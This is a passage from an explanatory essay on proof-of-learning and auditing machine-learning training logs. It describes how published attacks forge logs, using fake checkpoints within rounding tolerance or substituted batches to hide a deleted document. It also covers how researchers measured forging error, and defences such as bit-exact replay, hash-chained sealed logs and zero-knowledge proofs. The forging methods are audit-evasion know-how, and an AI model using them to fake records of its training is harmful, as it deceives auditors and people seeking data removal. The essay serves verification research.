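The verifier doesn't have to repeat the whole run. Jia and colleagues suggest checking the few stretches in each pass over the data where the weights changed most, because they expect faked training to produce unusually large jumps. Take a run of five passes with 1,000 steps each and a checkpoint every 50 steps, which makes 100 checkpoints. If the verifier checks two stretches per pass, it repeats 500 of the 5,000 steps, or 10%. With Q stretches per pass, S steps per pass and E passes, the share of the dataset that the developer has to reveal is on average

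1 − (1 − Q·k/S)^E

In this example that is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The developer has to reveal so much because each pass shuffles the data again, so the checked stretches contain mostly different examples. A hospital might find this much disclosure hard to accept.

A model that started from another model's weights needs a log for that earlier model too, and so on back to random weights. Without this chain, someone could steal a finished model, train it for a few more steps and present the short log as proof of having made it. The chain would also help with a deletion order, because model B's log could show no training on the disputed photos even if B started from a model that was trained on them.

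### How to fake a log

Proof-of-learning was meant to establish who had trained a model, and the evidence for its security was experimental. A year later, the original team and Congyu Fang showed that it was easy to defeat. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks that produce a passing log with a fraction of the computation that earlier attacks needed.

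Fang and colleagues start from the tolerance that a verifier has to allow for rounding differences between runs. An earlier attack exploited this tolerance by choosing initial weights and placing fake checkpoints along a straight line from them to the finished weights. If the line is 10 units long and the tolerance is 0.1, 200 fake checkpoints are 0.05 apart. The attacker alters the training examples until they hardly move the weights, so when the verifier repeats a stretch of training, the result is within the tolerance. Fang and colleagues found that a verifier could stop this attack by using shorter stretches and a smaller tolerance, but their own attacks work under a wide range of settings.

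Checking only the largest updates creates another weakness, because an attacker can arrange for the verifier to pick genuine steps. Fang and colleagues also currently see no way to prove that faking a log must take as much computation as training. Such a proof would require knowing whether having the final weights makes it easier to construct a plausible training path to them, which is an open problem in learning theory.

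A false claim of removal is harder to detect than theft. A thief has only the finished weights and must invent a whole training history, whereas a developer pretending to have removed a document already has a genuine log and needs to change only the batches that contained it. The checkpoints don't change, so the size of each update stays the same, and looking for unusually large updates won't reveal the forgery.

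### Measuring the forger's error

The best reply to forging so far is that the published attacks are too inaccurate. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, trained four small networks, repeated the training steps many times, and measured how much the results varied. They then forged batches in the same runs and compared the forging errors with that variation.

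When a forger had to replace a whole batch, the resulting error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in two of the three number formats tested. In the third, bfloat16, which keeps fewer digits, it was about 100 times as large. A verifier who knew the normal level of error would have caught every one of these forgeries.

But a request to delete one document usually affects a single example in a large batch, and the results for that case were much less reassuring. With bfloat16 and one example in 100 replaced, the forger's error was sometimes as small as the honest error, and otherwise about ten times as large. Forging was easiest when the model already predicted the example well, because such an example has a small gradient and is easy to replace. Large language models commonly train in bfloat16 with very large batches. The size of these models might make forging harder, but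 it would be unwise to rely on that, and the networks in these experiments, with under 6 million weights, were too small to show it.

Choosing the tolerance is also difficult. On one network, repeating a run on the same type of processor gave errors of about 0.00000001, while moving it to another type gave errors of up to 0.000001. A verifier who set the tolerance from the first figure would reject an honest developer who had used different hardware.

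Bit-exact training removes this difficulty because every repetition gives the same bits. The verifier can set the tolerance to zero, so a forged batch has to match exactly. Suliman and colleagues cite a proof by Baluta and colleagues that existing attacks can't produce an exact match. They suspect, but haven't proved, that finding a valid substitute batch is computationally infeasible even for simple models. Donaghy and colleagues argue that without reproducible arithmetic, even fully open models such as OLMo and Apertus can't be verified, because rounding differences could hide a few poisoned documents.

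### Sealing the log before anyone asks

Requiring a developer to commit to its log when training ends also makes forgery harder. A developer can forge a log most easily after learning which document it needs to hide, but once it has committed to the log, it can't rewrite the batches when a deletion request arrives two years later.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system of this kind for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. After each training step, the provider computes a hash of that step's record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. Each record also includes the hash of the one before, so an altered record would no longer match the hash stored in the next one. Once the provider has sealed the whole log, the auditor picks steps at random and repeats the training from the nearest earlier checkpoint up to each chosen step. Xia and colleagues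 reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

Random checks are better at finding widespread cheating than a single false step. An auditor who checks 10 of 200 steps has a 41% chance of picking at least one false step if there are ten, 23% if there are five, and 5% if there is one. These odds improve somewhat if the auditor also repeats the steps leading up to each chosen one. A developer who knew during training that a source was unlicensed, and falsified only the step that used it, would probably not be caught.

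Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of catching a fault by checking more of the steps with unusual losses or update sizes. In tests with a 7-billion-weight model, the group of most unusual steps contained 9 of the 15 steps where the provider had changed the learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 where it had skipped an update. On a smaller model, the method shortened the audit by 49% and 67% for two kinds of learning-rate change but lengthened it by 38% for skipped updates. They calculated how many steps to check using the positions of the faults, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

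Checking every training step would close the gap. Donaghy and colleagues propose sharing the work among many volunteers, each repeating a few of OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps on an ordinary computer. If volunteers picked steps at random, covering all of them would take about 960,000 checks, because many checks would be duplicates. Assigning steps to volunteers would avoid most of the duplicates. This works for a small model whose data is public, but a company with private data would have to let trusted auditors see that data.

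Zero-knowledge proofs might avoid that disclosure. They let a developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data or the weights, although producing the proofs takes a lot of extra computing. Schemes differ widely in what they prove. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a checkpoint reaches a stated score on data the auditor chooses. The proof doesn't cover the training corpus, so it can't support a claim that a document was removed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* ties the proof to a record of the data's origin, and *zkUnlearner* (2025) covers unlearning itself, with defences against two published forging methods.

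Even a perfect proof of training can't establish that the developer had a right to the data. Xia and colleagues exclude from their scope harmful data that the provider logged correctly, because repeating a step with a poisoned document gives exactly the recorded result. Similarly, identical copies of an article from a licensed archive and a pirate site produce the same gradient, so a replay can't show which copy the developer used. An auditor needs the contract and the download records to determine that.
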